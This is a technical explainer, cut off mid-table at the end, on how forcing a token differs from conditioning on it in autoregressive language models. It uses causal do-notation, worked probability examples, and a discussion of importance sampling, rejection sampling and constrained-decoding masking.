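# Forcing a token versus conditioning on it in autoregressive language models

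## What does it mean to force a token, and what does it mean to condition on one?

A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Most current models are autoregressive, meaning they give a probability for each possible next token, given all the tokens before it. Because such a model writes one token at a time, a person can force a token by stopping the model, replacing the last token with a different one, and letting it continue. To condition on a token, a person instead leaves the model alone, collects many of its texts, and looks only at those in which the model produced the token itself.

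Forcing a token and conditioning on it can lead to quite different words around that token, but the two are easy to confuse because both end in texts with the same token in the same place. Statisticians have long dealt with the same difference in medicine and economics, where observing that something happened and making it happen support different conclusions.

### How a model writes a text

In their tutorial slides, researchers at the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems (MPI-SWS) give the example of a user asking a model "What is your favorite color?" To produce each token of the answer, a neural network takes in the question and the answer so far, and outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A sampler then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, and the program appends it to the text. The program feeds the longer text back into the network and repeats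 the process, so "My" grows into "My favorite" and eventually into "My favorite color is blue." In ordinary generation, the program never revises a token it has already added.

The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its steps. Suppose, with invented figures, that the model gives "My" a probability of 0.4 as the first token, then "favorite" 0.9, "color" 0.95, "is" 0.98 and "blue." 0.5. Multiplied together these come to about 0.17, so roughly one answer in six would begin with that sentence. The general statement is the chain rule of probability, which *Sampling via Decision-Flow* (2026) gives in a form close to this one:

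$$p(x_1,\dots,x_T)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}p(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Here $x_t$ is the token at position $t$, and the vertical bar means "given". Stopping needs a probability too. In *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (2026) a special terminal symbol competes with the ordinary tokens at each step, and the text ends when the sampler draws it. (Software often sharpens or trims the network's probabilities before the draw. The probabilities that matter here are the ones the draw actually uses.)

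The prefix $h$ is all the tokens before a chosen position, $a$ is the token at that position, and the continuation $y$ is all the tokens after it. A rollout is one continuation sampled from a given prefix. Two rollouts from the same prefix usually differ because the sampler makes fresh random draws each time.

These probabilities come from training, which for an assistant has two stages. In pretraining, developers adjust the network until it predicts the next token well across a very large body of text, most of it written by people. Post-training is everything they do afterwards to turn the network into an assistant, such as training it on examples of good answers or rewarding answers that people prefer. After post-training, the model still writes from left to right, but with different probabilities.

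### Seeing and doing

Suppose that every evening a cook looks over her larder, chooses a dish, cooks and eats it, and then looks over the larder again. A visitor who finds her making instant noodles can guess that the larder is nearly empty, because with more in it she would probably have cooked something better. On another evening, somebody orders her to make instant noodles whatever she has in. She looks over the larder as usual, then obeys. A visitor who knows about the order learns nothing about the larder from the noodles. The example is adapted from one that nostalgebraist, a LessWrong contributor, gave to a reader unsure what the second case added to the first; the exchange appears in *All of jbco's Comments + Replies*.

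Some invented numbers help. Out of a hundred evenings, let the larder be bare on 30 and well stocked on 70. Left to herself, the cook makes noodles on 24 of the bare evenings (eight in ten) and on 7 of the others (one in ten). The visitor who sees noodles must therefore be there on one of 31 evenings, and on 24 of those the larder is bare. Before seeing the noodles he should have put the probability of a bare larder at 30 per cent, and now he should put it at about 77. Bayes' rule is the general form of this calculation:

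$$P(\text{bare}\mid\text{noodles})=\frac{P(\text{noodles}\mid\text{bare})\,P(\text{bare})}{P(\text{noodles})}=\frac{0.8\times 0.3}{0.31}\approx 0.77$$

Conditioning reweights the possible states of the larder, so each gains or loses probability in proportion to how likely it made the noodles. In practice, this can be as simple as filtering records. Pearl and Mackenzie give an example with shoppers in *The Book of Why*. To find how likely someone who buys toothpaste is to buy dental floss as well, you take the records of all customers, keep those who bought toothpaste, and count how many of them bought floss.

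Ordering the noodles calls for different notation, because the visitor's 77 per cent would be wrong. In *The Seven Tools of Causal Inference, with Reflections on Machine Learning*, the computer scientist Judea Pearl (2019) writes $P(y\mid x)$ for the probability of $y$ given that one has observed $x$, and $P(y\mid do(x))$ for the probability of $y$ when one has set $x$ oneself. For the cook, $P(\text{bare}\mid do(\text{noodles}))$ is still 0.3. The notation can mislead, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Causal Models* warns, because $do(x)$ describes a changed process, not an event that might occur among the hundred evenings. *Language Models as Causal Effect Generators* (2024) defines an intervention as replacing whatever normally determines a variable with a fixed value. The cook's choice of dish no longer depends on the larder, but everything else in her evening works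 as before, so she still eats noodles.

On evenings when she chose noodles herself, the shelves tend to be bare after dinner, but when somebody ordered noodles, they are about as full as on any other evening. This is because the noodles don't empty the shelves. The earlier state of the larder influences both what she cooks and what she finds afterwards. That makes it a confounder, something that influences two things so that they go together without one causing the other. If the visitor can't look into the larder, its state is also a latent variable for him, an unobserved fact that shapes what he does observe. A confounder doesn't have to be latent. If the larder door were open, he could see how much was there and wouldn't need the noodles as a clue.

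Confounding can account for an entire association. *A cubical formalisation of topos causal models* (2026) contains a minimal example in which a hidden binary variable determines both $X$ and $Y$, and $X$ has no effect on $Y$. Observing $X$ is then enough to know $Y$ for certain, but setting $X$ to either value gives no information about $Y$.

### Two piles of text

Suppose Anna and Ben give the same model the same request, to write a short restaurant review. Both want reviews whose twentieth token is "unfortunately".

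To force the token, Anna lets the model write twenty tokens of a review, replaces the last with "unfortunately", and has the model continue from there. She repeats this from the original request until she has many reviews. To condition on the token, Ben has the model write thousands of complete reviews without editing them, and keeps only those with "unfortunately" as token 20. He may have to throw out nearly all of them.

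In Anna's pile, the model writes the first nineteen tokens of each review as it usually would. If it usually praises restaurants, most of her reviews open with praise, and the next word is "unfortunately" regardless of what came before. Sometimes the word fits ("The pasta was superb and our waiter very kind, but"). Often it appears where no writer would have put it, such as halfway through the name of a dish or directly after "the chef came out to". The model then continues from there.

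Ben's pile has few such accidents, because it mostly contains reviews in which "unfortunately" had a reasonable probability of coming next. More of them open with a long wait, a lost booking, or praise that is already leading up to a "but". Selecting reviews by the word changed the mix of openings, just as seeing the noodles changed the visitor's estimate of what was in the larder. Openings that made the word likely are more common in his pile than in the model's ordinary output, and those that made it unlikely are almost absent. Anna's method doesn't change the mix, because she chose the word without regard to the opening.

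The endings differ as well, because the model continues from the whole text so far. A review that has complained from the start will probably keep complaining, while one that has been positive for nineteen tokens may criticize the parking and then return to praise. Anna would be wrong to attribute the whole difference between her endings and Ben's to the word "unfortunately", because both sets of reviews contain it. The difference comes from the openings. The prefix is the confounder because it influences both the twentieth token and what follows.

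In the basic sampling process, a word affects what follows in the same way whether the model chose it or someone forced it. If Anna and Ben each have a review with the same nineteen opening tokens, the probabilities for everything after "unfortunately" are identical, because the network computes them from the tokens, which are the same. So the two piles differ only in how often each opening occurs. How large that difference is, and when it vanishes, depends on the formulas for the two distributions.

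The larder was latent because the visitor could not see it, but anyone can read the prefix of a text. The latent variables here are facts about where the text came from. When a person writes a review, these include facts the page may not state, such as whether the meal was good, what the reviewer knows about cooking, or whether the owner is a friend. Such facts shape the whole text, so a single word can be evidence about them. A model trained on human writing has learned from text in which words are evidence in this way. Should it then treat a word that it drew at random, or one that Anna typed, as evidence about the reviewer's evening? *Shaking the foundations* (2021) argues that a symbol $x$ and its intervened version $do(x)$ are "best seen as entirely different symbols", since different conclusions follow from each. But an ordinary transcript does not distinguish them, so Anna's "unfortunately"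 and Ben's appear as the same token.

People often ask what one particular review would have said if token 20 had been different and nothing else about the run had changed. This is a counterfactual question, and we can't answer it from either pile. To define the counterfactual, we have to count the sampler's random numbers as part of the run. In *Heads or Tails* (2025), the sampler takes the model's probabilities and a random number between 0 and 1 and returns a token, so the prompt and the list of random numbers together determine the entire text. The counterfactual text is the one we get by changing the token and keeping the same random numbers. Anna's reviews use new random numbers after the change, so each is a possible continuation but not the counterfactual text.

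### Where people force tokens

The most familiar forced text is the prompt, the request or document that a user gives the model. The model takes the prompt as given, rather than sampling it, and computes probabilities for what comes next. In a chat, special markers separate the user's turn from the model's, so the network at least receives a signal that the prompt came from the user.

A prefill is text that someone else places, with no such sign, at the start of the model's own turn or inside it, and the model continues as if it had written the words itself. Anthropic's documentation page *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* recommends the technique for skipping preambles, getting output in a fixed format, and keeping the model in character in role-play. A developer who wants structured data, for example, can supply the opening bracket. A later version of the page excludes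 prefills when the model reasons at length before answering. According to the release notes for Agno's *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026), an update to a toolkit for building AI agents, Claude 4.6 and later models do not support prefilling the assistant's message at all. Anyone who runs a model on their own machines can still prefill its turn with any text.

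A prefill is on-policy if the model would plausibly have produced it at that point, and off-policy if not. (The terms come from reinforcement learning, where a policy is the rule a system uses to choose its actions.) An opening bracket is on-policy if the model was about to write one anyway. A cheerful agreement to a request that the model nearly always refuses is off-policy, and so is "unfortunately" after "the chef came out to". A prefill can also start on-policy and drift off-policy. The distinction is a matter of degree and depends on the prefix as much as on the words of the prefill.

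Researchers force tokens when they edit a model's reasoning. Many recent models write out intermediate steps before they answer. To find out whether a step mattered, a researcher can delete it, or replace a correct figure with a wrong one, then sample several rollouts from the edited text and compare the answers with those from the original. The network itself doesn't change. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) calls this sort of change to the token sequence before the model runs an "input token edit", to distinguish it from changes to the numbers inside the network. Such an edit can show that the output is sensitive to a word, but not where in the network the model uses it.

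Software that constrains a model's output format forces tokens, often without the user noticing. If a program needs valid JSON, a common format for passing data between programs, the software can check at each step which tokens the format allows, set the probability of all the others to zero, and let the sampler choose among the rest. The model's probabilities still affect the choice when the format allows several tokens, but when it allows only one, such as a colon after a field name, the software has forced that token as if someone had typed it.

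## How do the two distributions differ, and when do they agree?

Anna's forced reviews and Ben's selected ones differ only in how often each opening occurs. The size of that difference is easier to work out for a model with only two openings. Suppose it writes short diary entries that begin either "It was sunny. I left home with my" or "It was rainy. I left home with my". The next token is "umbrella" or "hat", and the rest of the entry may mention wet shoes.

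Suppose the model opens an entry with sun with probability 0.9 and with rain with probability 0.1. It writes "umbrella" with probability 0.02 after the sunny opening and 0.5 after the rainy one. If an entry contains "umbrella", the model later mentions wet shoes with probability 0.05 on a sunny day and 0.6 on a rainy one.

### The two formulas

The chain rule lets us split the probability of a whole text into three parts, one for the prefix $h$, one for the token $a$ and one for the continuation $y$:

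$$p(h,a,y)=p(h)\,p(a\mid h)\,p(y\mid h,a)$$

When a program forces "umbrella", the probability $p(a\mid h)$ no longer has any influence on which texts come out, so it disappears from the product:

$$p(h,y\mid do(a))=p(h)\,p(y\mid h,a)$$

Conditioning leaves $p(a\mid h)$ where it was, and divides by $p(a)$, the total probability of the selected texts, so that the probabilities again add up to one:

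$$p(h,y\mid a)=p(h)\,\frac{p(a\mid h)}{p(a)}\,p(y\mid h,a),\qquad p(a)=\sum_h p(h)\,p(a\mid h)$$

Both formulas use the same continuation probability, $p(y\mid h,a)$, and differ only in the weight of each prefix, by the factor $p(a\mid h)/p(a)$. This factor is above one when the token is more likely after that prefix than it is on average, and below one when it is less likely.

In the diary, $p(a)$ is 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.068, so the model writes "umbrella" in about 7 per cent of its entries. The factors and the resulting shares are:

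| Opening | Share when forced | Probability of "umbrella" | Factor | Share when conditioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunny | 90% | 0.02 | 0.29 | 26.5% |
| Rainy | 10% | 0.5 | 7.35 | 73.5% |

Forcing leaves rain at 10 per cent, as in the model's ordinary output. Averaged over the two openings, the share of forced entries that mention wet shoes is 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.6, or 10.5 per cent. The same average with the conditioned shares is about 45 per cent. Using the conditioned figure to predict how often wet shoes appear after we type "umbrella" into the model's entries would overestimate the rate by a factor of more than four.

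Conditioning also preserves the relative probabilities of the texts that meet the constraint. *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (Lipkin, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025) treats this as the mark of proper conditioning. If one umbrella entry is three times as likely as another in ordinary output, it is still three times as likely after conditioning. Forcing changes these ratios. A sunny umbrella entry gains a factor of 25 relative to a rainy one (0.5 divided by 0.02), because producing it no longer requires the model to sample an unlikely token.

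### Why the model's beliefs don't matter

The derivation of the conditioned figure uses only the chain rule and Bayes' rule, and doesn't assume that the model infers rain from the umbrella. *The Role of Generator Access in Autoregressive Post-Training* (2026) defines an autoregressive generator as just a family of next-token distributions, one for each prompt and each possible string of tokens so far. The formulas hold exactly for any such family, even a network with random weights that produces gibberish, as long as we know its probabilities.

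As with Ben's reviews, the reweighting comes from selecting texts. Nothing goes back to change "sunny" to "rainy" in an entry when "umbrella" appears.

Some diaries might reach the same position without mentioning the weather. The model may then be more likely to write about rain after "umbrella", whether or not the word was forced, because the two go together in human writing. That tendency is part of $p(y\mid h,a)$, which appears in both formulas, so it can't explain any difference between them.

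The 73.5 per cent is exact only for entries this model generates. If real diarists carry umbrellas on sunny days more often than the model's diarists do, the figure for real diaries will be lower, and neither formula can correct for that.

### The same result in causal statistics

Forcing a token is a special case of the general recipe for interventions that comes with Pearl's notation. The recipe starts from a graph with an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly influences. The joint probability is then the product of each variable's probability given its direct causes. *Local Characterizations of Causal Bayesian Networks* describes the standard reading, in which we intervene on a variable by cutting the arrows that lead into it. This removes the factor for the variable we set and leaves the others unchanged, which gives what Pearl in 1993 called a "truncated product".

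For a text, the graph has an arrow from every token to every later one. Cutting the arrows into "umbrella" removes $p(a\mid h)$ and leaves the formula for forcing. In *Directed Information and Pearl's Causal Calculus*, Raginsky (2011) shows that Tatikonda and Mitter independently constructed the same distributions as Pearl while studying communication channels with feedback. They conditioned each factor on the entire history, as a language model does, and omitted the factors for the variables being set. Raginsky also proves that setting a variable can affect only variables downstream of it, which is why rain stays at 10 per cent.

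Often we care only about the ending, and then we add up over the prefixes:

$$p(y\mid do(a))=\sum_h p(h)\,p(y\mid h,a),\qquad p(y\mid a)=\sum_h p(h\mid a)\,p(y\mid h,a)$$

Statisticians call the first sum back-door adjustment. The back door is the path from the token back to its causes and from there forward to the outcome. To block this path, we look at the outcome separately for each value of the confounder, then average the results, weighting each value by how common it is overall. The adjustment set is the set of variables we separate by, which here is the prefix.

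In medicine, the usual difficulty is that some confounders were not measured. A doctor may have prescribed a drug because a patient looked frail, and the records may not mention the frailty. Raginsky derives the adjustment formula for when we observe all the direct causes of the variable we want to set. For a token, these are the prompt and the tokens before it, all of which we can observe. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (2021) places statements about observations and interventions in separate layers, and getting from one to the other requires at least a partial account of how the variables produce one another. For a language model, that account is complete because the program fixes the order in which the tokens appear.

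The adjustment set can be smaller than the whole prefix. If the diary entries began with a paragraph about breakfast that had no bearing on umbrellas or shoes, we could ignore it and adjust for the weather alone. Raginsky shows that a set of earlier variables suffices exactly when, once we know their values, observing the token and setting it give the same distribution for the ending.

Lecture slides from the University of Lübeck give an equivalent form of the adjustment, which divides the joint probability by the probability of the action given its causes. In the notation for texts, that is

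$$p(y\mid do(a))=\sum_h \frac{p(h,a,y)}{p(a\mid h)}$$

This lets us estimate the result of forcing from texts without forced tokens. In 10,000 ordinary entries, "umbrella" will occur on average in 180 of the 9,000 sunny ones and 500 of the 1,000 rainy ones. Of these 680 entries, 309 (9 sunny and 300 rainy) mention wet shoes, which is the 45 per cent from before. To estimate the result of forcing, we count each sunny entry 50 times, because its probability of containing "umbrella" was one in 50, and each rainy entry twice, because its probability was one in two. The 680 entries then count as 9,000 sunny and 1,000 rainy entries. Those that mention wet shoes count as 450 plus 600, or 1,050 of the 10,000, which is 10.5 per cent.

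The method's weakness is that its answer can depend heavily on a few entries. Here, nine sunny entries with wet shoes, each counted 50 times, make up over two fifths of the answer, and a smaller sample might contain three of them or fifteen. For anyone who can run the model, it is usually better to force the token and observe the output.

*Deep Autoregressive Models as Causal Inference Engines* (2024) uses the correspondence in the opposite direction, to answer causal questions about data. It writes each record as a sequence of observed confounder, action and outcome, in that order, and trains an autoregressive model on these sequences. The confounder corresponds to the prefix and the outcome to the continuation. This single model supplies every probability needed for the adjustment. Whether the answer is true of the patients or customers in the records depends on whether the assumed causal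 diagram is right. Any confounder missing from the records will also be missing from the model.

### How large the gap is

A common measure of how far one distribution lies from another is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. We take the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities of a text, and average it over texts drawn from the first distribution. For the conditioned and forced distributions, the continuation has the same probability in both, so it cancels from the ratio and only the prefixes remain:

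$$D\big(p(h,y\mid a)\,\|\,p(h,y\mid do(a))\big)=\sum_h p(h\mid a)\,\log\frac{p(h\mid a)}{p(h)}$$

The ratio inside the logarithm is the factor $p(a\mid h)/p(a)$ again. In the diary, the sum is 0.735 × log 7.35 + 0.265 × log 0.29, or 1.14 nats. (A nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits.) If someone is trying to tell whether a stack of umbrella entries came from forcing or from conditioning, and it came from conditioning, each entry will on average multiply the odds in favour of conditioning by about three.

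If a reader sees only whether each entry in the stack mentions wet shoes, the divergence falls to 0.40 nats. The openings differ more than the endings because the ending depends only partly on the weather.

The divergence depends on which distribution comes first. If the forced distribution comes first, it is infinite whenever some prefix never leads to the token, because that prefix occurs among the forced texts but not the conditioned ones. This can't happen with the conditioned distribution first, since every prefix in the conditioned texts also occurs in ordinary output, and therefore among the forced texts.

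So far the gap belongs to one token. To get a figure for the position as a whole, we can compute the divergence for each token the model might write there and average, giving each token the probability with which the model writes it. The result is the mutual information between token and prefix, which measures how much, on average, learning one tells us about the other:

$$\sum_a p(a)\,D\big(p(h\mid a)\,\|\,p(h)\big)=I(H;A)$$

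The divergence for "hat" is just 0.014 nats, because learning that a diarist took a hat lowers the probability of rain only from 10 to about 5 per cent. The average is 0.068 × 1.14 + 0.932 × 0.014, or roughly 0.09 nats.

Raginsky derives the result from directed information, a more general quantity that he defines as this same average divergence between observing and setting, for any group of variables. He splits it into two terms. The first is the mutual information between the variables we set and those that are not downstream of them. The second covers the downstream variables, given the others. When we force a token and look at the whole text, the second term is zero because the continuation follows the same rule whether we set the token or observe it. *Directed Information* (2026) restates the gap between intervention and observation as a divergence of this kind, so the gap cannot be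 negative.

The gap for a particular token can be large even when the average is small. Here, the gap for "umbrella" is more than ten times the average. People who force tokens rarely choose ones the model would have written anyway, so the average for the position may be a poor estimate of the gap in their own case.

The divergence for a single token can't exceed $-\log p(a)$, because $p(a\mid h)$ can't exceed one and so the factor can't exceed $1/p(a)$. This ceiling is 2.69 nats for "umbrella" and about 0.05 nats for a token that the model writes in 95 per cent of its texts. Lipkin and colleagues use the same expression for a different comparison. When a constraint rules out some of the next tokens, the distribution over the permitted ones diverges from the unconstrained distribution by exactly minus the logarithm of the probability that the constraint holds.

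Keeping a record of the tokens we overwrite shows why forcing and conditioning differ so little when the token is likely. Pyro, a programming language for probability models, does something similar. Its "do" operation replaces a sampled value with a fixed one, but also creates a fresh sample under the same name that doesn't affect the rest of the program. Suppose we force "umbrella" in every diary entry and note what the model would have written. In 6.8 per cent of the entries, it would have written "umbrella" anyway. These entries follow the conditioned distribution exactly, and 73.5 per cent of them are rainy. In the other 93.2 per cent, where we overwrote "hat", about 5 per cent are rainy. The forced distribution combines the two groups. The more often the model would have chosen the token by itself, the larger the first group is, and the closer forcing comes to conditioning.

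The two distributions tend to differ more when the inserted text is longer. We can treat an inserted phrase as one long token, whose probability after a given prefix is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it. If each token of a five-token phrase is twice as likely after rain as after sun, the whole phrase is 32 times as likely, and conditioning on it will shift the distribution over openings much more than conditioning on any one of its tokens.

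### Special cases

The two distributions are the same when the entire prefix is fixed, because there is only one prefix to weight. *Shaking the foundations* gives the same result for a hidden state of the world. Once the state is known, conditioning on an action and intervening on it lead to the same prediction. The prefix has to be fixed right up to the forced token. A fixed prompt isn't enough if the model writes nineteen tokens of its own before the forced one, because those tokens will vary.

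The first token of a text has no prefix, so $p(a\mid h)$ is $p(a)$ and the factor is one. The same is true of a whole passage at the start, such as a prompt, which is one reason people so often speak of prompting as conditioning. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes a prompt as conditioning on those tokens existing in the world. Within the model's own distribution, prompting could equally well be called forcing.

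The two distributions can still differ for the human writing the model learned from. In *A Tale of Two Structures*, Alabdulmohsin and Steiner (2025) consider a hidden context, such as an author's intention, that influences both the beginning of a text and the rest. They derive two formulas with the same form as the ones above, with the context in place of the prefix and the beginning in place of the token. On their account, a prompt is an intervention, but the model has learned the conditional distribution. This difference depends on a variable outside the text, and the sampling process has no such variable.

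The two distributions also agree when the token is equally likely after every prefix. If the model wrote "umbrella" with probability 0.068 in sun and rain alike, the word would carry no information about the weather, and wet shoes would have a probability of 10.5 per cent whether the word was forced or conditioned on. Other tokens at the same position may still be informative. The endings can also agree when the prefixes don't. If "umbrella" is again more likely in rain, but wet shoes follow it with probability 0.3 whatever the weather, both methods give wet shoes a probability of 30 per cent. Comparing only the endings would then miss the difference in the weather, since it rains in 10 per cent of the forced entries and 73.5 per cent of the conditioned ones.

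If the model gives a token probability zero at some position, conditioning on that token is undefined, because there are no texts to keep and $p(a\mid h)/p(a)$ becomes zero divided by zero. Forcing the token still works, because the model gives next-token probabilities after any string, including strings it would never produce.

The theory of causation requires a similar assumption. *Quantifying causal influences* (2012) assumes that each mechanism has a defined response even to combinations of causes that never occur, and notes that nobody can learn these responses from observational data. With a language model, we can run the network to find the response. It is less certain that the response is sensible, since the training data may have contained nothing like the forced text.

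Networks rarely give a token a probability of exactly zero, but software that removes unlikely tokens before the draw does so routinely. Suppose it removes "umbrella" after the sunny opening, where its probability was only 0.02, and changes nothing else that matters. "Umbrella" can then follow only the rainy opening, so conditioning on it gives rain a probability of 100 per cent and wet shoes 60 per cent. Forcing it still gives 10 and 10.5 per cent. The gap between the two distributions grows from 1.14 to 2.30 nats.

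The last case is an event with no fixed position, such as the word "umbrella" appearing anywhere in the entry. To condition on it, we keep only the entries that contain the word, and the only difficulty is sampling them without generating many that don't. Forcing it is ambiguous until we choose a position, because the event is that "umbrella" is the first token, or the second, or any later one. Huber, in *Intervening is Imaging is Conditioning*, notes that the usual causal models allow interventions that set particular variables to particular values, while an intervention on an "or" needs more structure than those models contain. A rule for choosing the position would supply that structure.

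The effect of forcing a token depends on the rule for where to put it. If we put "umbrella" after the weather, the share of rainy entries stays the same. If we make it the first word of the entry, the model has not yet written about the weather and may well write about rain more often. *Shaking the foundations* makes the general point that setting an action changes the probabilities of a hidden state that causally follows it, just as observing the action would. Even forcing a token at a fixed position requires a rule for texts that end before that position.

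### Is forcing a kind of conditioning after all?

The philosopher Huber argues that intervening on a variable is itself a form of conditioning. When we intervene, we condition on the proposition that somebody made the variable have a certain value, which is more informative than the observation that it has that value.

His proof first widens the set of possibilities to include worlds that break the causal model's ordinary rules. We get the ordinary probabilities by conditioning on the rules holding and nobody intervening. To get the probabilities after an intervention, we condition instead on the intervened variable having the value we chose and the rules for all the other variables holding. So in a large enough space of possibilities, the do-operator is unnecessary.

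Statisticians can do the same with an extra variable, known as a regime indicator, that records how the data came about. For the diary, add a switch $s$ with two settings. When it is off, the model draws its own token. When it is on, the program writes "umbrella". If the setting has nothing to do with the opening, then

$$p(h,y\mid do(a))=p^{*}(h,y\mid s=\text{on}),\qquad p(h,y\mid a)=p^{*}(h,y\mid a,\,s=\text{off})$$

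where $p^{*}$ is the distribution that includes the switch. Both sides of the comparison are now ordinary conditional probabilities.

Forcing doesn't seem to require a special kind of probability, and the notation $do(a)$ is optional. Control engineers have long worked without it. As *Shaking the foundations* explains, they treat an action as an index that picks one distribution out of a family, so the action never has a probability, and their calculations give the same results as if they had intervened.

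Even if we call both operations conditioning, the conditions are different and give different probabilities. Rain has a probability of 10 per cent given that the switch is on, and 73.5 per cent given that it is off and the model wrote "umbrella". The model's own distribution over texts doesn't include the switch, so conditioning it on "umbrella" gives 73.5 per cent. To get 10 per cent, we have to know that somebody intervened, or drop the factor $p(a\mid h)$ ourselves.

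The equation also holds only under a causal assumption, that the switch's setting is independent of the opening. If an editor turned the switch on only after reading a rainy opening, every entry with the switch on would be rainy, and conditioning on the switch would give 100 per cent where forcing gives 10. In Huber's construction, the corresponding condition is that no intervention changes the probabilities of the background variables, which have no causes within the model. He adds that without any causal assumptions, the distinction between being true and being made true disappears.

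Someone who sees the entries without the switch sees a mixture of the two distributions. Suppose an editor forced "umbrella" in a random tenth of the entries, then mixed them back in with the rest. The word would now appear in 16 per cent of all entries, and in most of these the editor would have put it there. Among the umbrella entries, 34 per cent would be rainy and 24 per cent would mention wet shoes. Both percentages would fall as the edited share grew. To work back to either of the original distributions from "umbrella" alone, the reader would need to know how many entries the editor had changed.

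## How can a model that writes left to right be conditioned on something that comes later?

Conditioning the diary on "umbrella" should raise the share of rainy openings from one in ten to nearly three in four. But the model writes the opening before it reaches that word, and ordinary generation never revises the opening. A program can still produce the right share by taking the later word into account when it chooses the opening, or by letting the model write as usual and then discarding, reweighting or rewriting the results.

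### Looking ahead

Let $C$ be any event that we can check once a text is finished, for instance that a certain token is "umbrella", that the text ends in "dog", or that the whole of it is valid JSON. Bayes' rule, applied to a single step, gives the probability that each next token should have:

$$p(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1},C)=\frac{p(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})\;P(C\mid x_1,\dots,x_t)}{P(C\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})}$$

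The new factor in the numerator is the lookahead term, the probability that $C$ comes true if the model writes this token and then continues as usual. The denominator only makes the probabilities add up to one. Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues (2025) give this rule for texts that must obey a grammar in *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy*.

In the diary, the lookahead term for "umbrella" is 0.02 after the sunny opening and 0.5 after the rainy one. Combining these with the model's own probabilities for the weather gives 26.5 per cent for sun and 73.5 per cent for rain. A program that draws the weather with those probabilities and then writes "umbrella" produces entries from left to right, without discarding any, and each one is an exact draw from the conditioned distribution.

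So writing left to right does not, in principle, prevent conditioning on something later. But the lookahead term is very hard to compute for a real model, because the network gives probabilities only for the next token. *Controllable Generation via Locally Constrained Resampling* (Ahmed, Chang and Van den Broeck, 2024) uses the example of a sentence that must end in "dog". Computing the exact probability of that ending would require adding up the probabilities of all sentences that end in "dog". With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{50}$ possible ten-token continuations.

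Summing over a large number of possibilities can be manageable if the tokens are independent, because a program can compute partial sums and reuse them many times. Ahmed and colleagues mention the constraint that exactly $k$ of $n$ yes-or-no variables are true, for which computing the total takes only quadratic time when the variables are independent. But in a language model, each token's probability depends on the entire history, so a sum computed for one history can't be reused for another.

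### Rejection sampling

Ben used rejection sampling for the restaurant reviews: he generated texts and kept only those that satisfied the condition. This method requires a way to check whether a text satisfies $C$, but no lookahead or access to the model's probabilities. The texts it keeps follow the conditioned distribution exactly. It keeps about 68 of 1,000 diary entries.

On average it takes $1/P(C)$ runs to get one text that satisfies $C$, or about 15 for the umbrella. This soon becomes impractical as conditions get stricter. When Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for test scripts for the database engine SQLite, only 2 of 500 conformed to the grammar they were checked against. A program can save some time by abandoning each text as soon as it breaks a rule, but it still has to start as many texts.

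### Forcing with weights

We can also get the conditioned distribution from forced texts by weighting them. The two distributions differ by the factor $p(a\mid h)/p(a)$, so we can force "umbrella" in every entry and weight each entry by $p(a\mid h)$, the probability that the model would have written the word there itself. The denominator $p(a)$ is the same for every entry, so it doesn't affect their relative weights.

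This is importance sampling. We draw samples from a convenient distribution, called the proposal, and weight each one by its probability under the target distribution divided by its probability under the proposal. *Grammar Control for Language Learning with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) describes the weight as a correction for sampling from the wrong distribution.

Out of 1,000 forced entries, about 900 are sunny with a weight of 0.02 each, 18 in total. The other 100 are rainy with a weight of 0.5 each, 50 in total. Rain therefore has 50/68 of the weight, or 73.5 per cent. All 1,000 entries contribute, but so unequally that they're worth far fewer than 1,000 ordinary samples. A common measure of what they are worth is the effective sample size:

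$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}=\frac{68^2}{900\times 0.02^2+100\times 0.5^2}\approx 182$$

Forcing with weights thus gives the equivalent of about 182 samples, compared with 68 for rejection. In large samples, forcing with weights never does worse than rejection on this measure. No weight can exceed one, so the sum of the squared weights is at most the sum of the weights. Therefore $n_{\text{eff}}$ is at least the sum of the weights, which is the number of texts rejection would keep on average. The two are equal only when every opening makes the token either certain or impossible.

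The effective sample size can be badly misleading in small samples because it measures how uneven the weights are only among the texts we happened to draw, and an important opening may not be among them. If we generate only 20 entries, there's a 12 per cent chance that all of them are sunny. Every weight would then be 0.02, and the formula would give a perfect 20 even though the estimated probability of rain would be zero.

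Anyone who needs unweighted texts can resample by drawing from the weighted set with replacement, with each text's chance proportional to its weight. Some texts will then appear several times.

### Why masking isn't conditioning

Many conditions concern the whole text, so there is no single token to force. Software that enforces a format such as JSON instead uses masking, which blocks the forbidden tokens at each step and scales up the probabilities of the rest. In general, this gives a different distribution from conditioning on the finished text being valid.

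*Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (Dang, Song and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a model that writes three binary digits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. The text must contain exactly one 1, so the valid strings are 001, 010 and 100. The model gives all three the same probability, so each should have probability 1/3 after conditioning.

With masking, both digits are allowed at the first step, so half the strings begin with 1. These must all be 100, which therefore has probability 1/2. The strings that begin with 0 divide evenly between 001 and 010, which get 1/4 each. Lookahead would change the probabilities of the first digit. After a 1, the model has a 1/4 chance of finishing with two zeros, and after a 0, it has a 1/2 chance of writing exactly one 1 in the two places left. A 0 should therefore come first twice as often as a 1. Masking misses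 this difference because it replaces the lookahead term with one if any valid ending exists and zero if none does.

We can also describe the error in terms of forcing. Whenever masking leaves only one digit, it forces that digit, and the probability the model gave it drops out of the product. Masking forces two digits of 100, but only one digit of each of the others. Keeping track of how much probability was still allowed at each step gives the weights that would put this right:

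| String | Probability under masking | Probability allowed at each step | Weight (product) | Masking × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 001 | 1/4 | 1, 1, 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/8 |
| 010 | 1/4 | 1, 1, 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/8 |
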